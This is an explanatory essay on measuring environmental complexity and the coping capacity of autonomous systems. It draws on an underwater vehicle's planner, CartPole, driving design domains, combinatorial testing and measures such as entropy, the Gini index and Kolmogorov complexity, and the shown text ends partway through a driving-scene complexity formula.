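# Measuring environmental complexity and the capacity of autonomous systems to cope with it

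## What do environmental complexity and coping capacity mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot, or a software agent that edits files and runs commands. Engineers usually develop these systems in settings they control, such as a simulator, a fenced yard or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), then release them into settings they control much less. A system that worked in the first setting may fail in the second. Roughly, environmental complexity is what increases between the two settings, and coping capacity is how much of that increase a system can take before its performance drops below an acceptable standard. Both terms need more precise definitions, which a case can help supply.

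### The underwater vehicle

Mark Wilson, James McMahon and David Aha wrote planning software for autonomous underwater vehicles and described it in *Bounded Expectations for Discrepancy Detection in Goal-Driven Autonomy* (2014). In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues used this software as an example to argue that developers need to know how complex an environment is before they send a system into it.

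The software uses an approach that its designers call goal-driven autonomy. It makes a plan and computes an expectation for each action, which is the set of values that the state of the world should have at that point in the plan. As the vehicle moves, the software compares the expectation with the sensor readings. If it finds a mismatch, or discrepancy, it searches for an explanation, a new goal or a new plan, then repeats the cycle.

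This worked in the simulator because each change in perception meant a change in the state of the world. The correspondence broke down at sea because sensors are noisy, and many different readings can belong to the same state for the planner's purposes. The software treated each variation as a discrepancy and replanned, and by then the next variation had arrived. Doctor and colleagues write that a robot in this loop can freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users. They add that, before the repair, the vehicle effectively could not complete any non-trivial task.

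They describe the repair as putting perceptions into bounding boxes, so that many slightly different readings counted as one state and the existing planner could work with them. *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects*, a later paper on the same kind of planner, describes the 2014 method more exactly. The planner keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable instead of a single value, and it applies each action's effect to both bounds, so an effect f changes the interval (x↓, x↑) to (f(x↓), f(x↑)). Intervals on several variables together make a box, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same mechanism.

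In the later paper's example, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and burns between 0.9 and 1.1 units per time step. After two steps north, the planner expects a reading from 7.8 to 8.2. It therefore continues if the reading is 7.9, whereas a planner that expected exactly 8 would raise a discrepancy.

The rover's interval widens with every step (after five steps it runs from 4.5 to 5.5), and the wider it gets, the more real problems can go undetected inside it. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, a 2014 paper by Roberts, Vattam, Wilson, McMahon, Aha and colleagues, describes the same trade-off for a vehicle that a current pushes off its path. The software can widen the bounds on the expected path, but it will then ignore any later departure within them. Or it can repair the plan, which takes time and may be unnecessary.

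It is unclear how far to trust the account of the failure at sea, which comes from Doctor and colleagues. They describe it partly as something that happened and partly as something that "will tend to" happen to software of this sort. They are close to the source, since Doctor works at the Naval Research Laboratory, where Wilson and Aha did their work, and they thank Aha for his comments. Wilson and Aha, in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, confirm that they put goal-reasoning software aboard real vehicles and had it direct them using sensor feedback. None of this gives a failure rate, but the mechanism is plausible and the underlying problem persists. According to *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), changing conditions and sensor uncertainty frequently make a vehicle's overall plan outdated or infeasible in mid-mission,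 which is why designers add a second planner that keeps correcting the immediate path from live sensor data.

### The terms

The *operating environment* is everything outside the system that can affect whether it succeeds: objects, other agents, weather, rules and infrastructure. The *system* here is the vehicle with its motors, sensors and software. A camera on the hull belongs to the system, while a radar someone else uses to track the vehicle belongs to the environment. The *task* is what the system has to achieve, such as travelling from one point to another.

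A *constraint* is a limit on what the environment can contain or do. Some constraints are chosen, such as fences and speed caps. The world in the vehicle's simulator never produced two readings for one state, which is also a constraint, though the simulator's users may not have thought of it as one. Simulators have many such limits. Doctor and colleagues imagine a simulator that contains a single type of fish, in one colour and size, that only swims forward in a straight line. A richer simulator might contain hundreds of types of marine life, from very small to very large, that move in schools, follow one another, fight and eat each other.

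*Environmental complexity* is how many different situations an environment can present, how varied they are, and how the things in it interact. Variety matters because a thousand identical fish on straight courses produce many situations that are much alike. Interaction matters because a few animals that react to one another can produce situations that no list of the animals would reveal. The set of all distinguishable situations is the environment's *state space*, and for most places outside a game or a simulator nobody can write it down. An environment whose possible contents cannot be listed in advance is an *open world*.

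*Novelty* has two competing definitions in this literature. Doctor and colleagues define it as any element of the environment that was absent from the system's training environments. They also describe SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which concentrated on violations of the stated or unstated assumptions in a system's model of the world. The second definition is more useful for judging whether a system will cope. A fish of an unfamiliar colour is novel under the first definition, but it violates no assumption of a vehicle that steers by sonar. Sensor noise hardly seems novel, but it violated the one assumption on which the whole planner depended.

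*Coping capacity* is the range of environments in which a system still performs its task to a stated standard. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2019) uses a similar idea, resilience, which it defines as a vehicle's ability to perform its mission reliably across a wide range of changing and uncertain environments. It treats the "performance boundaries", where a small change in the environment makes the vehicle fail, as the hard thing to find. Coping capacity can therefore end abruptly. Before its repair, the underwater vehicle worked in the simulator but not beyond it. Doctor and colleagues report that it operated successfully in the open ocean afterwards, which extends its coping capacity, but "the open ocean" doesn't specify the range of currents, depths and visibility.

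The words "to a stated standard" matter because a vehicle's coping capacity depends on the standard chosen. Roberts and colleagues draw a waypoint task with a preferred corridor around the planned path and an outer box that the vehicle should avoid leaving. If a current carries the vehicle out of the corridor but not out of the box, it fails only under the stricter standard of staying in the corridor. Its coping capacity is larger under the looser standard, even though the vehicle and the water are the same.

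### Intrinsic and extrinsic complexity

Which situations count as distinct in a state space depends on the system distinguishing them. Doctor and colleagues account for this by separating *intrinsic complexity*, which does not depend on which system acts in the environment, from *extrinsic complexity*, which depends on the system, its goals and its skills. In their example, a rock in a robot's path is the same object whichever robot encounters it, but it is insignificant to a bulldozer and an obstacle to a robot vacuum cleaner. Sensors make a similar difference, since a camera with three colour channels and one with hundreds will produce very different sets of readings from the same scene.

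Doctor and colleagues classify the "environment space" and the "task solution space" as intrinsic. The environment space is everything the surroundings contain, and the task solution space is the number and diversity of paths that complete the task. They classify the scoring of the system's performance, the possible goals, the plans a planner could generate, and the system's physical skills (hardware) and mental skills (software and knowledge) as extrinsic.

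The task does not fit neatly into the division between intrinsic and extrinsic complexity. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) called extrinsic complexity "agent- and task-dependent" in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, an earlier version of the same work. The later version drops the task from that description, though both versions count the paths to a task's completion as intrinsic. This is defensible, because once somebody has fixed the entrance and exit of a maze, the routes between them are the same for every robot. But a goal-driven vehicle that changes its own goals also changes which routes are relevant. For such a system, whoever measures the complexity has to choose where to draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic, and state that choice.

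The underwater vehicle shows why the distinction is useful. Intrinsic complexity rose when the vehicle moved from the simulator to the sea, because the sea contains more things in more combinations. Extrinsic complexity rose too, because the number of different readings that one state produces depends on the sensor as well as the water. The repair left the sea as complex as before and reduced only the extrinsic part, and the vehicle began to work. Measuring the sea alone would not have explained the improvement, and someone who watched only the vehicle might have concluded that the sea had become simpler. Doctor and colleagues say more generally that a measure is skewed if it includes only one of the two parts.

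### Complexity and difficulty

*Difficulty* is how hard a particular task is for a particular system in a given environment. Doctor and colleagues use the word a little more narrowly, to mean the challenge that a specific novelty poses within a space of possibilities, and they use *complexity* to describe the space itself. The wider sense of difficulty is more convenient because tasks can be hard without containing anything new.

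A task can be hard in a very simple environment and easy in a very complex one. Chess has a tiny environment, with few kinds of object and interaction, but beating a strong opponent takes a great deal of computation and strategy. Doctor and colleagues compare it with a driverless car that has to move forward one metre in a real street, which may contain thousands of unique objects, other agents and interactions. Almost none of the street's complexity bears on the task, and the task is trivial if the car has a built-in command for moving forward one metre.

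The example does depend on an undemanding standard. If the car has to move one metre without touching anybody, and a child may be crouching in front of the bumper, the contents of the street matter again, because the car has to check that nobody is in the way before it moves. The way is usually clear, so the task is easy on average but hard in the worst case. This suggests that the environment affects short, simple tasks more than it seems to, although complexity and difficulty are still not the same thing.

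A task can even become easier as its environment becomes more complex. If the number of available paths in a maze rises from two to ten, the search gets harder when only one path is correct, but not when every path leads to the exit. Adding a boulder makes the maze more complex because it introduces a new class of object, but if the boulder blocks wrong turnings, the robot has fewer of them to try and the task is easier.

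Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex environment are necessarily more difficult or only more difficult in expectation, and whether anyone can study difficulty independently of complexity. The mazes are evidence against a necessary link. A link in expectation is much more plausible and matches the common intuition that a long straight country road is easier to drive than a busy city at night, but testing it would require data from many tasks and many systems. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), use "environment complexity" more broadly, for classes of environment and task together, including the difficulty of reaching the objective. A developer cannot use a score based on this definition to determine whether a system failed because its surroundings were complex or because its task was hard.

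Success at a hard task in a small environment is weak evidence that a system has the capacity to cope with a large one. For example, playing chess well shows only that a program can cope with a chessboard.

Developers can write down limits on what a system has to cope with. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of operating conditions for which a developer has designed a system. The *operational domain* is the surroundings the system may actually encounter, including any it was not designed for. For the underwater vehicle, the simulator's assumptions served as a sort of unwritten ODD, and the sea was the operational domain. Writing those assumptions down might not have helped, because a developer might well have listed depth, current and visibility without thinking to list the assumption that each state of the world produces one reading.

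Three problems follow. First, anyone who lifts a constraint needs to know how much complexity this adds, which may be far more than the constraint suggested. Second, comparing environments or systems requires a way to measure both the complexity and the capacity to cope with it, although part of the complexity depends on the system being tested. Third, it is unclear whether an ODD, as a list of conditions, can measure either one or only specifies where a developer has promised that the system will work.

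## How does complexity grow when constraints are removed?

Suppose a driverless car's surroundings have ten attributes, such as weather, light, road surface, slope and traffic density, and each can take four values. There are then 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If a developer fixes seven of the attributes, for instance by testing only in a flat, dry, empty yard in daylight, 4³ = 64 combinations remain. Each attribute the developer then allows to vary multiplies the count by four, first to 256, then to 1,024, and eventually back to 1,048,576 when all seven vary.

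Engineers often express such counts in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one combination. The yard's 64 combinations take 6 bits and the full set takes 20. Removing each constraint adds 2 bits, which multiplies the number of combinations by four. How quickly the developer's work grows depends on how the attributes act together. If the car's response to rain doesn't depend on the slope or the light, the developer can check each attribute separately, and the work grows about as slowly as the number of bits. But if any attribute can change the effect of any other, the developer may have to check every combination.

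In general, the count is a product, v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ, where k is the number of attributes and each v is the number of values that one attribute can take. Relaxing a limit on something that already varies therefore increases the count only a little. For example, adding a fifth kind of weather multiplies it by only 1.25. Adding a moving object increases the count much more, because it adds several attributes, each of which is another factor in the product.

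### CartPole in two and three dimensions

In CartPole, a standard practice problem for programs that learn, the program has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Doctor and colleagues compare the usual two-dimensional version with a three-dimensional one, in which the cart can roll anywhere on a floor, the pole can lean in any direction, and balls move around in the same space. They divide every position and angle into 100 steps and every velocity into 10.

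| Part of the state | Two dimensions | Three dimensions, one ball |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 100 | 100² |
| Cart velocity | 10 | 10² |
| Pole angle | 100 | 100³ |
| Pole angular velocity | 10 | 10³ |
| Ball position | none | 100³ |
| Ball velocity | none | 10³ |
| **Product** | **10⁶** | **10²⁴** |

Their printed product for three dimensions mistakenly has 10³ for the ball's position, where their own assumptions give 100³. As printed, the product comes to only 10²¹, but their stated total of 10²⁴ is correct.

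Freeing the cart and the pole raises the count from 10⁶ to 10¹⁵, and the single ball multiplies it by another 10⁹, to 10²⁴. A second ball would bring the total to 10³³, and four balls, the most that the authors allow, would bring it to 10⁵¹. If the balls are identical, their order doesn't matter, which divides the last figure by only 24.

The exact exponents are not very reliable because they depend on the choice of precision, which Doctor and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Steps that are too coarse may make it impossible to balance the pole, while steps that are too fine create states that nobody can tell apart. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 for each position and angle changes neither world, but it raises the two-dimensional count to 10⁸, the three-dimensional count to 10³², and the ratio between them from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴.

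The counts also leave out anything that stays fixed during a game, such as gravity, friction and the length of the pole. In two dimensions, Doctor and colleagues name eight such features with ten values each, and letting them vary between games gives 10¹⁴ possible starting situations. A task can also become much harder while the number of states stays the same. When they raise gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, the game still has 10⁶ states, but they report that a standard learning program's average performance fell by about half in earlier experiments.

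### What comes in when a constraint goes

The SAIL-ON programme's working group on novelty sorted novelties into eight levels, from simpler cases that involve a single thing, such as a ball, to phenomena that involve many things at once. Doctor and colleagues show that the programme covered objects in its first phase and rules, goals and events in its third.

Driverless vehicles provide examples of every level. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik list the factors they found relevant in various autonomous vehicle projects. They do not use the SAIL-ON levels, but the factors fit those levels fairly well.

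| SAIL-ON level | What is new | Examples from Koopman and Fratrik |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | Bouncing drink cans, water-filled potholes |
| Agents | Things with a will of their own | Farm animals, children |
| Actions | What those agents do | Crossing in mid-block, speeding |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Vegetation that overhangs the road |
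| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Herds, funeral processions |
| Rules | Limits that apply to everything | Lanes that change direction by time of day |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Attempted carjacking |
| Events | Chains of changes that nobody directly willed | Landslides, floods |

Relations and interactions need at least two participants, so the number of possible ones grows faster than the number of participants. Ten things form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Goals add variety even when the scene looks the same. Somebody who stands in front of a car with a raised hand may be directing traffic or trying to steal the car, and Koopman and Fratrik list both cases.

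The levels do not rank novelties by difficulty. SAIL-ON's teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to accommodate, which would be redundant if the levels already measured difficulty. A new object such as a downed power line can be more dangerous than a new rule about lanes.

Koopman and Fratrik compare their lists with a much shorter one from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which in 2017 described a vehicle's operating conditions by road type, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". They have found that the "other" conditions can make a long list that is hard to draw up without significant experience. Their own lists have eight headings for operating conditions, 17 for objects and events, four for manoeuvres and 21 for faults and limitations of the vehicle. Most headings cover many items. The one for weather and related conditions, for example, includes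 icing, glare, electromagnetic interference and vibration.

Koopman and Fratrik treat the four areas as the axes of a single space. A developer should either declare each combination outside the intended operation or make sure the vehicle handles it. Taking just one heading from each area gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations. This figure is very rough, since some headings describe the vehicle's abilities rather than its surroundings, and several items can occur together. They also warn developers against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because in a large fleet some vehicle will encounter it.

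A constraint stated in a few words may hold many of these factors fixed. In his post *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, Koopman gives the example of Canton Avenue, unofficially the steepest street in the world, which is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. Its upper half is cobbled, its sidewalk has stairs, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A developer who widens the permitted area around the city centre by a few miles removes the limits on slope, surface and grip through what looks like a single change to a map, and on this street all three affect the car together.

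### Why the product overstates the growth

Multiplying the numbers of values also counts combinations that cannot occur. Suppose that one attribute is temperature (hard frost, near freezing, mild or hot) and another is precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow). Four of the 16 pairs combine sleet or snow with mild or hot weather. Removing them cuts the ten-attribute total by a quarter, to 786,432, so excluding a few impossible pairs makes little difference. A developer would have to rule out three quarters of all the combinations to offset removing the constraint on even one attribute.

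Correlation between attributes can have an effect of that size. Releasing an attribute multiplies the count by the number of values it can still take given the others. If this number is two instead of four, seven releases take the yard from 64 combinations to 8,192 instead of about a million. If weather and traffic fully determine the state of the road surface, releasing it adds no combinations. Often the other values are possible but rare, and then a plain count exaggerates the variety that a car meets in practice. Entropy corrects for this by weighting situations by their frequency. Koopman and Fratrik acknowledge in a footnote that their four axes are coupled, and they leave constructing independent ones to future work. The figure of 11,424 should therefore be lower, but their lists don't show by how much.

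Rules also shrink the space of possible situations. Doctor and colleagues use the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where nine squares that can each be empty, X or O give 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only about 6,000 remain if the players have to take turns. Traffic law restricts which lanes cars may use in each direction. But while a game program can refuse an illegal move, road users can break the law, and Koopman and Fratrik class speeding and mid-block crossing as common violations. Traffic law makes many situations rarer but not impossible, so a developer cannot exclude them as a game designer can.

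A larger state space may come with an easier task. Suppose a robot must search a maze with ten successive forks of two branches each, which gives 1,024 routes. Boulders across the wrong branch at three of the forks add to the state space but leave only 128 routes to search. Similarly, a car that leaves an empty yard meets traffic, but it also gets help from lane markings, signals and drivers whose behaviour shows where the road goes.

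The number of situations probably grows explosively in most environments, though more slowly than the simple product implies, and difficulty does not necessarily increase with it.

### How many combinations does a developer have to test?

A developer may not need to test all million combinations, which would be impossible with a car on a test track. *Pairwise testing* uses a small set of tests in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them. If no value pair were repeated, 16 tests would be enough, but some repetition is unavoidable here, so more are needed.

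Mathematicians call such a set a covering array, and they know its smallest possible size only in special cases. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) put the minimum for ten four-valued attributes between 19 and 24, so 24 tests are enough to cover all 720 pairs. The number hardly increases with more attributes. Colbourn and colleagues also found a set of 24 for twelve attributes, which have almost 17 million combinations, and a set of 25 for thirteen.

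It does increase quickly if the developer wants to cover larger groups of attributes. For the ten attributes, Colbourn and colleagues give these bounds for groups of two to six:

| Attributes taken together | Value combinations to cover | Fewest tests that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 19 to 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 76 to 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 304 to 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,216 to 2,044 |
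| 6 | 860,160 | 4,864 to 11,197 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, a car might lose its lane only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the markings are worn. A pairwise set includes each pair of these conditions, but possibly in three different tests, all of which the car would pass. Each test contains 120 three-way combinations, so 24 tests contain at most 2,880 of the 7,680 and leave out at least 4,800.

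How much this growth matters depends on how many conditions real failures involve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004, and its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises the result as an "interaction rule". According to this rule, one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and all or nearly all involve no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) wrote that a fault requiring seven had not yet appeared. If the rule holds for a system, testing all six-way combinations comes close to testing everything. With ten attributes, this takes at most 11,197 tests, about 1% of the full set.

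Pairwise testing alone gives much less assurance. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that the method could identify 50 to 97 percent of faults, depending on the investigation. Results varied similarly in a study of RAX, software that planned a spacecraft's operations autonomously. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that tests of all pairs of input values detected over 80 percent of RAX's bugs in two classes that concerned whether the planner found a feasible path, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

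The interaction rule is the best argument that combinatorial growth is manageable, but it is unclear how well it applies to roads as opposed to programs. A software tester can set an input to an exact value and usually get the same result twice, but nobody can set the glare on a wet road so precisely. If a car fails on one pass in fifty, a single test of the right combination will probably miss the failure. A vision system that has learned from examples may also respond to many small features of a scene together, so its failures might involve more than six factors. NIST does not guarantee that testers will find every defect. In 2019, Koopman and Fratrik described managing combinations as an "essential next step" for driverless vehicles, because a combination can be dangerous even after developers have dealt with each factor in it.

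### From a long list to an open world

All of these calculations need a list of attributes and their possible values. CartPole with four balls has about 10⁵¹ states, too many for any computer to visit, but the list still defines them all, and we can check whether a given situation is one of them. An open world has no such list, so its state count is undefined, not just very large, and better hardware or cleverer sampling won't solve that.

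Koopman and Fratrik describe their lists as "almost certainly incomplete", despite the 50 headings and their experience of many projects. When Koopman posted the part on operating conditions and asked what was missing, a reader suggested an assessment of opportunities for malicious exploitation. The full paper mentions attacks under events and fault responses, but not under operating conditions. An item like this is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but no test shows that the list is now complete.

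Giving each of the ten attributes a fifth value, "other", to close the list raises the number of combinations to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, but it groups very different conditions together. "Other" weather might be volcanic ash or a swarm of locusts, and a car that copes with one may fail in the other. A tester can mark "other" as tested after trying a single example, so the total doesn't separately count the unlisted cases that made the world open.

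A missing attribute is worse than a missing value. Suppose the car's success also depends on an eleventh attribute with four values, such as the kind of electromagnetic interference nearby, and the test yard has only one kind. The eleventh attribute forms 160 value pairs with the other ten. The developer's 24 tests can cover at most 40 of them, but the records will still show complete pairwise coverage because the developer doesn't know the other 120 exist. The underwater vehicle's simulator misled its users in the same way, because it did not vary the number of sensor readings per state.

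Developers can respond by removing constraints gradually. University of York guidance on automated driving in an open context recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that the developer can implement with high confidence, then widening the conditions as validation continues. According to the guidance, continuous validation should improve the developer's understanding of both the environment and the system. Removing constraints gradually is sensible because a failure soon after a small change is easier to trace than one after a large change. But the developer may discover a missing attribute only when the system encounters it, and cannot know beforehand how many more the next change will introduce.

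## How can an environment's complexity be measured on its own?

Measuring intrinsic complexity means scoring an environment without referring to any particular system. Doctor and colleagues propose three measures: dimensionality (how large the space of situations is), sparsity (how thinly the useful information is spread through it) and diversity (how hard that information is to summarise). They prefer the term "estimating" to "measuring", because reducing an environment to a number always loses information. An estimate can still be useful if systems perform worse in environments that score higher. So far, there is better evidence of this for narrow measures, such as scores for obstacle courses, than for general ones.

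### Dimensionality

The dimensionality of a game or simulated world is the base-10 logarithm of its number of states. It is 6 for the 2D version of CartPole and 24 for the 3D version. Doctor and colleagues put it at about 80 for Monopoly and about 60 for a task in which a program gathers materials and makes a pogo stick in a world based on Minecraft.

The measure reflects the growth in possible combinations when constraints are removed but, as with CartPole, it depends on the chosen precision. In the Monopoly estimate, each of the four players and the bank can hold any of about 20,000 sums of money. Counting the money in steps of $100 would reduce the dimensionality by 10, even though few decisions in the game depend on a few dollars.

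For collections of images, Doctor and colleagues use a different formula:

D = log₁₀(pixels × channels × classes × pixel values × images)

CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, scores D = log₁₀(32 × 32 × 3 × 10 × 256 × 60,000) = 11.67. The formula multiplies the 3,072 values in each photograph by the 256 levels each value can take, whereas the number of possible pictures is 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Copying every photograph would raise D by 0.3 without adding anything new. The photographs' lower score, 11.67 against 24 for three-dimensional CartPole, therefore doesn't mean that they are simpler.

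Islam, Solaiman and colleagues, in *Domain Complexity Estimation for Distributed AI Systems in Open-World Perception Domain*, treat a raw count as an upper bound and *intrinsic dimensionality*, the number of independent ways in which the images vary, as a lower one. In a space with m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ, so the spacing of an image's nearest neighbours gives an estimate of m. If Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

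m = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

They cite a video of a rotating hand that scores only 3, despite its many pixels. This method allows for correlated attributes but covers only recorded variation. Islam and colleagues report that a score including such quantities correlates highly with a reference learning model, though on only three sets of small greyscale images.

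### Sparsity

Suppose the weather is clear for 97% of a car's driving time, with fog, ice and snow taking up 1% each. The *Gini index*, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, gives the concentration of such a set of numbers. If c₁ to c_N are the numbers in ascending order and C is their sum, the index is

S = 1 − 2 × Σ (cₖ/C) × (N − k + ½)/N, with k running from 1 to N.

The measure is 0 when all the numbers are equal and 1 − 1/N when all but one are 0. The weather scores 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four numbers.

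Doctor and colleagues chose the index because Hurley and Rickard (2009) found that only it and one other measure meet six conditions for sparsity. One condition is that moving value from a large entry to a small one must lower the score. Another is that adding entries close to zero must raise it. This is awkward for measuring environments, because the score can rise when the environment has not changed. For example, adding volcanic ash to the list of weather conditions with a probability of zero raises the score from 0.72 to 0.78.

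Doctor and colleagues also use "sparsity" for the share of possible action sequences that succeed. They estimate this share at 0.117 for two-dimensional CartPole and 0.054 for the three-dimensional version. In a drastically simplified pogo-stick task, where the program only has to reach a tree twelve steps away and break it, 792 of 43¹³ sequences succeed, or about 5 in 10¹⁹. The share is useful, but unlike the Gini index, it falls as sparsity rises.

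The two meanings conflict in their CartPole study. They trained about 1,400 programs for each world and computed the Gini index of the programs' scores, which was 0.092 in two dimensions and 0.026 in three. They regard this index as analogous to the share of successful sequences, and both are lower in three dimensions. But a lower share means that success is rarer, while a lower Gini index means only that the programs' scores were more alike. The index also isn't intrinsic to the environment, because it is computed from trained programs.

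### Diversity and entropy

To measure diversity, Doctor and colleagues mainly use Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N types, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and dividing H by its maximum, log₂ N, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Four equally likely kinds of weather would have 2 bits. The weather above has

H = 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.644 ≈ 0.24 bits,

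or 0.12 after normalisation. Entropy therefore captures how predictable the weather is. A record of the weather on 1,000 independent days would compress to about 242 bits, whereas four equally likely kinds would need 2,000.

Predictable weather can still be dangerous, however. If an hour of fog, ice or snow is a hundred times as dangerous as a clear hour, those three conditions account for 3/(3 + 0.97), or about 76%, of the crashes. A developer who took 0.24 bits to mean that the weather was nearly constant might test almost entirely in clear conditions. The entropy would also be the same if ice covered the road 97% of the time and clear weather were rare, because the formula uses only the probabilities, not the weather conditions they belong to.

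Doctor and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that entropy ignores how much the types differ, so four similar kinds of drizzle can score higher than clear weather with an occasional blizzard. They suggest adding the average distance between types and the number of distinct attributes, but their case studies use entropy alone. Neither addition would measure danger unless someone included danger in the distances or attributes.

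They also warn that entropy depends on the size of the bins, meaning how finely somebody divides the possibilities. The effect can be large, as the same weather shows:

| Division of the weather | Types | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, bad | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Clear, fog, ice, snow | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Clear in two equal temperature bands, fog, ice, snow | 5 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
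| Clear in four equal temperature bands, fog, ice, snow | 7 | 2.18 | 0.78 |

Using the same bins everywhere, as they recommend, makes comparisons fairer, but the bins may still be the wrong ones. If temperature doesn't affect the car, most of the entropy in the last row is irrelevant to it.

The table also casts doubt on their claim that diversity is highest when normalised entropy is close to 0.5. Under that rule, our weather would reach almost peak diversity just because somebody split the clear days into two types. They give no derivation for the claim, and entropy itself peaks at 1. The idea makes some sense, because at 0 the same thing always happens and at 1 every type is equally common, as in the static on an untuned television, so one might look for interesting variety in between. Multiplying the normalised entropy h by 1 − h would give a measure that peaks at exactly 0.5, but they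 don't propose such a measure.

They also apply the rule inconsistently. They interpret CIFAR-10's normalised entropy of 0.925 as low diversity, but a value near 1 for Monopoly as high complexity and a higher entropy in three-dimensional CartPole as higher diversity. They also calculate entropy from different quantities, using the brightness of pixels for CIFAR-10, the readings produced by random actions for CartPole, and each player's chance of winning for Monopoly. A simple lottery with four equal tickets would therefore score about the same as Monopoly.

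The high-gravity version of CartPole also tests the other two measures. It roughly halved a learning program's performance without adding any states, yet the share of successful action sequences fell only from 0.117 to 0.112, and the entropy of the readings fell from 20.6 to 17.6 bits. Anyone relying on these measures would have expected the new game to be about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.

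Results for text are more encouraging. Doctor and colleagues cite Remus and Ziegelmayer (2014), who scored collections of text by the rarity and richness of their words, their entropy and their homogeneity, and found that these scores correlated strongly with a standard classifier's performance. General measures may work better when the environments are of one kind and every score uses the same quantity.

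### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy computed from frequencies doesn't depend on arrangement. A floor of a million black and white tiles has an entropy of 1 bit per tile if half of them are black, whether they form a chessboard or fell at random. Kolmogorov complexity separates the two cases. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a complete description of the object:

K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x},

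where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A few lines of code print the chessboard, but the random floor almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits that contains the whole pattern. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines. This matters little for a huge object but can outweigh everything else for a small one.

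Pure noise scores highest because there are too few short programs to produce every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten bits. Nearly every string of coin tosses is therefore close to the maximum. But the colours don't matter to a robot that drives over the random floor, which may be as easy to cross as the chessboard. Similarly, a grainy video of an empty car park at night can have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a clean video of a busy junction.

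No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a billion bits. If the second program were only a million bits long, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. A file compressor gives an upper limit on K, but the limit may be far too high. For example, an ordinary compressor treats the first million digits of the square root of two as random, although a short program can print them.

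Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used K as a weight in their 2007 definition of universal intelligence, which scores a system π by its performance in all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ, and V is the system's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment's rules, including any probabilities, so a world of coin tosses counts as simple even though a record of its tosses is complex. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

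This weighting favors simple explanations and keeps the sum finite, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a system copes with complex surroundings. If a city street takes millions of bits to describe, success there adds almost nothing to the score. The reward is also part of μ, so K(μ) mixes the complexity of the task with that of the surroundings. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable.

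### Scores for driving scenes

Researchers who test driverless cars have mostly built scores from a list of things that seem to make driving hard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Quantification of Driving Scenarios with Dynamic Evolution Characteristics*, score a single moment of a drive as

C = (C₁ + C₂) × C₃.

C₁ combines weather, illumination and time of day, and C₂ combines obstacles and slipperiness. Each factor runs from 0 for the easiest condition to 1 for the hardest, and a factor that correlates strongly with the others gets less weight. C₃ covers the other road users:

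C₃ = β × V × Σ f(x, z) × ln(1 + e^type) × ln(1 + e^occlusion), with f(x, z) = ½e^(−|x|) + ½e^(−|z|).

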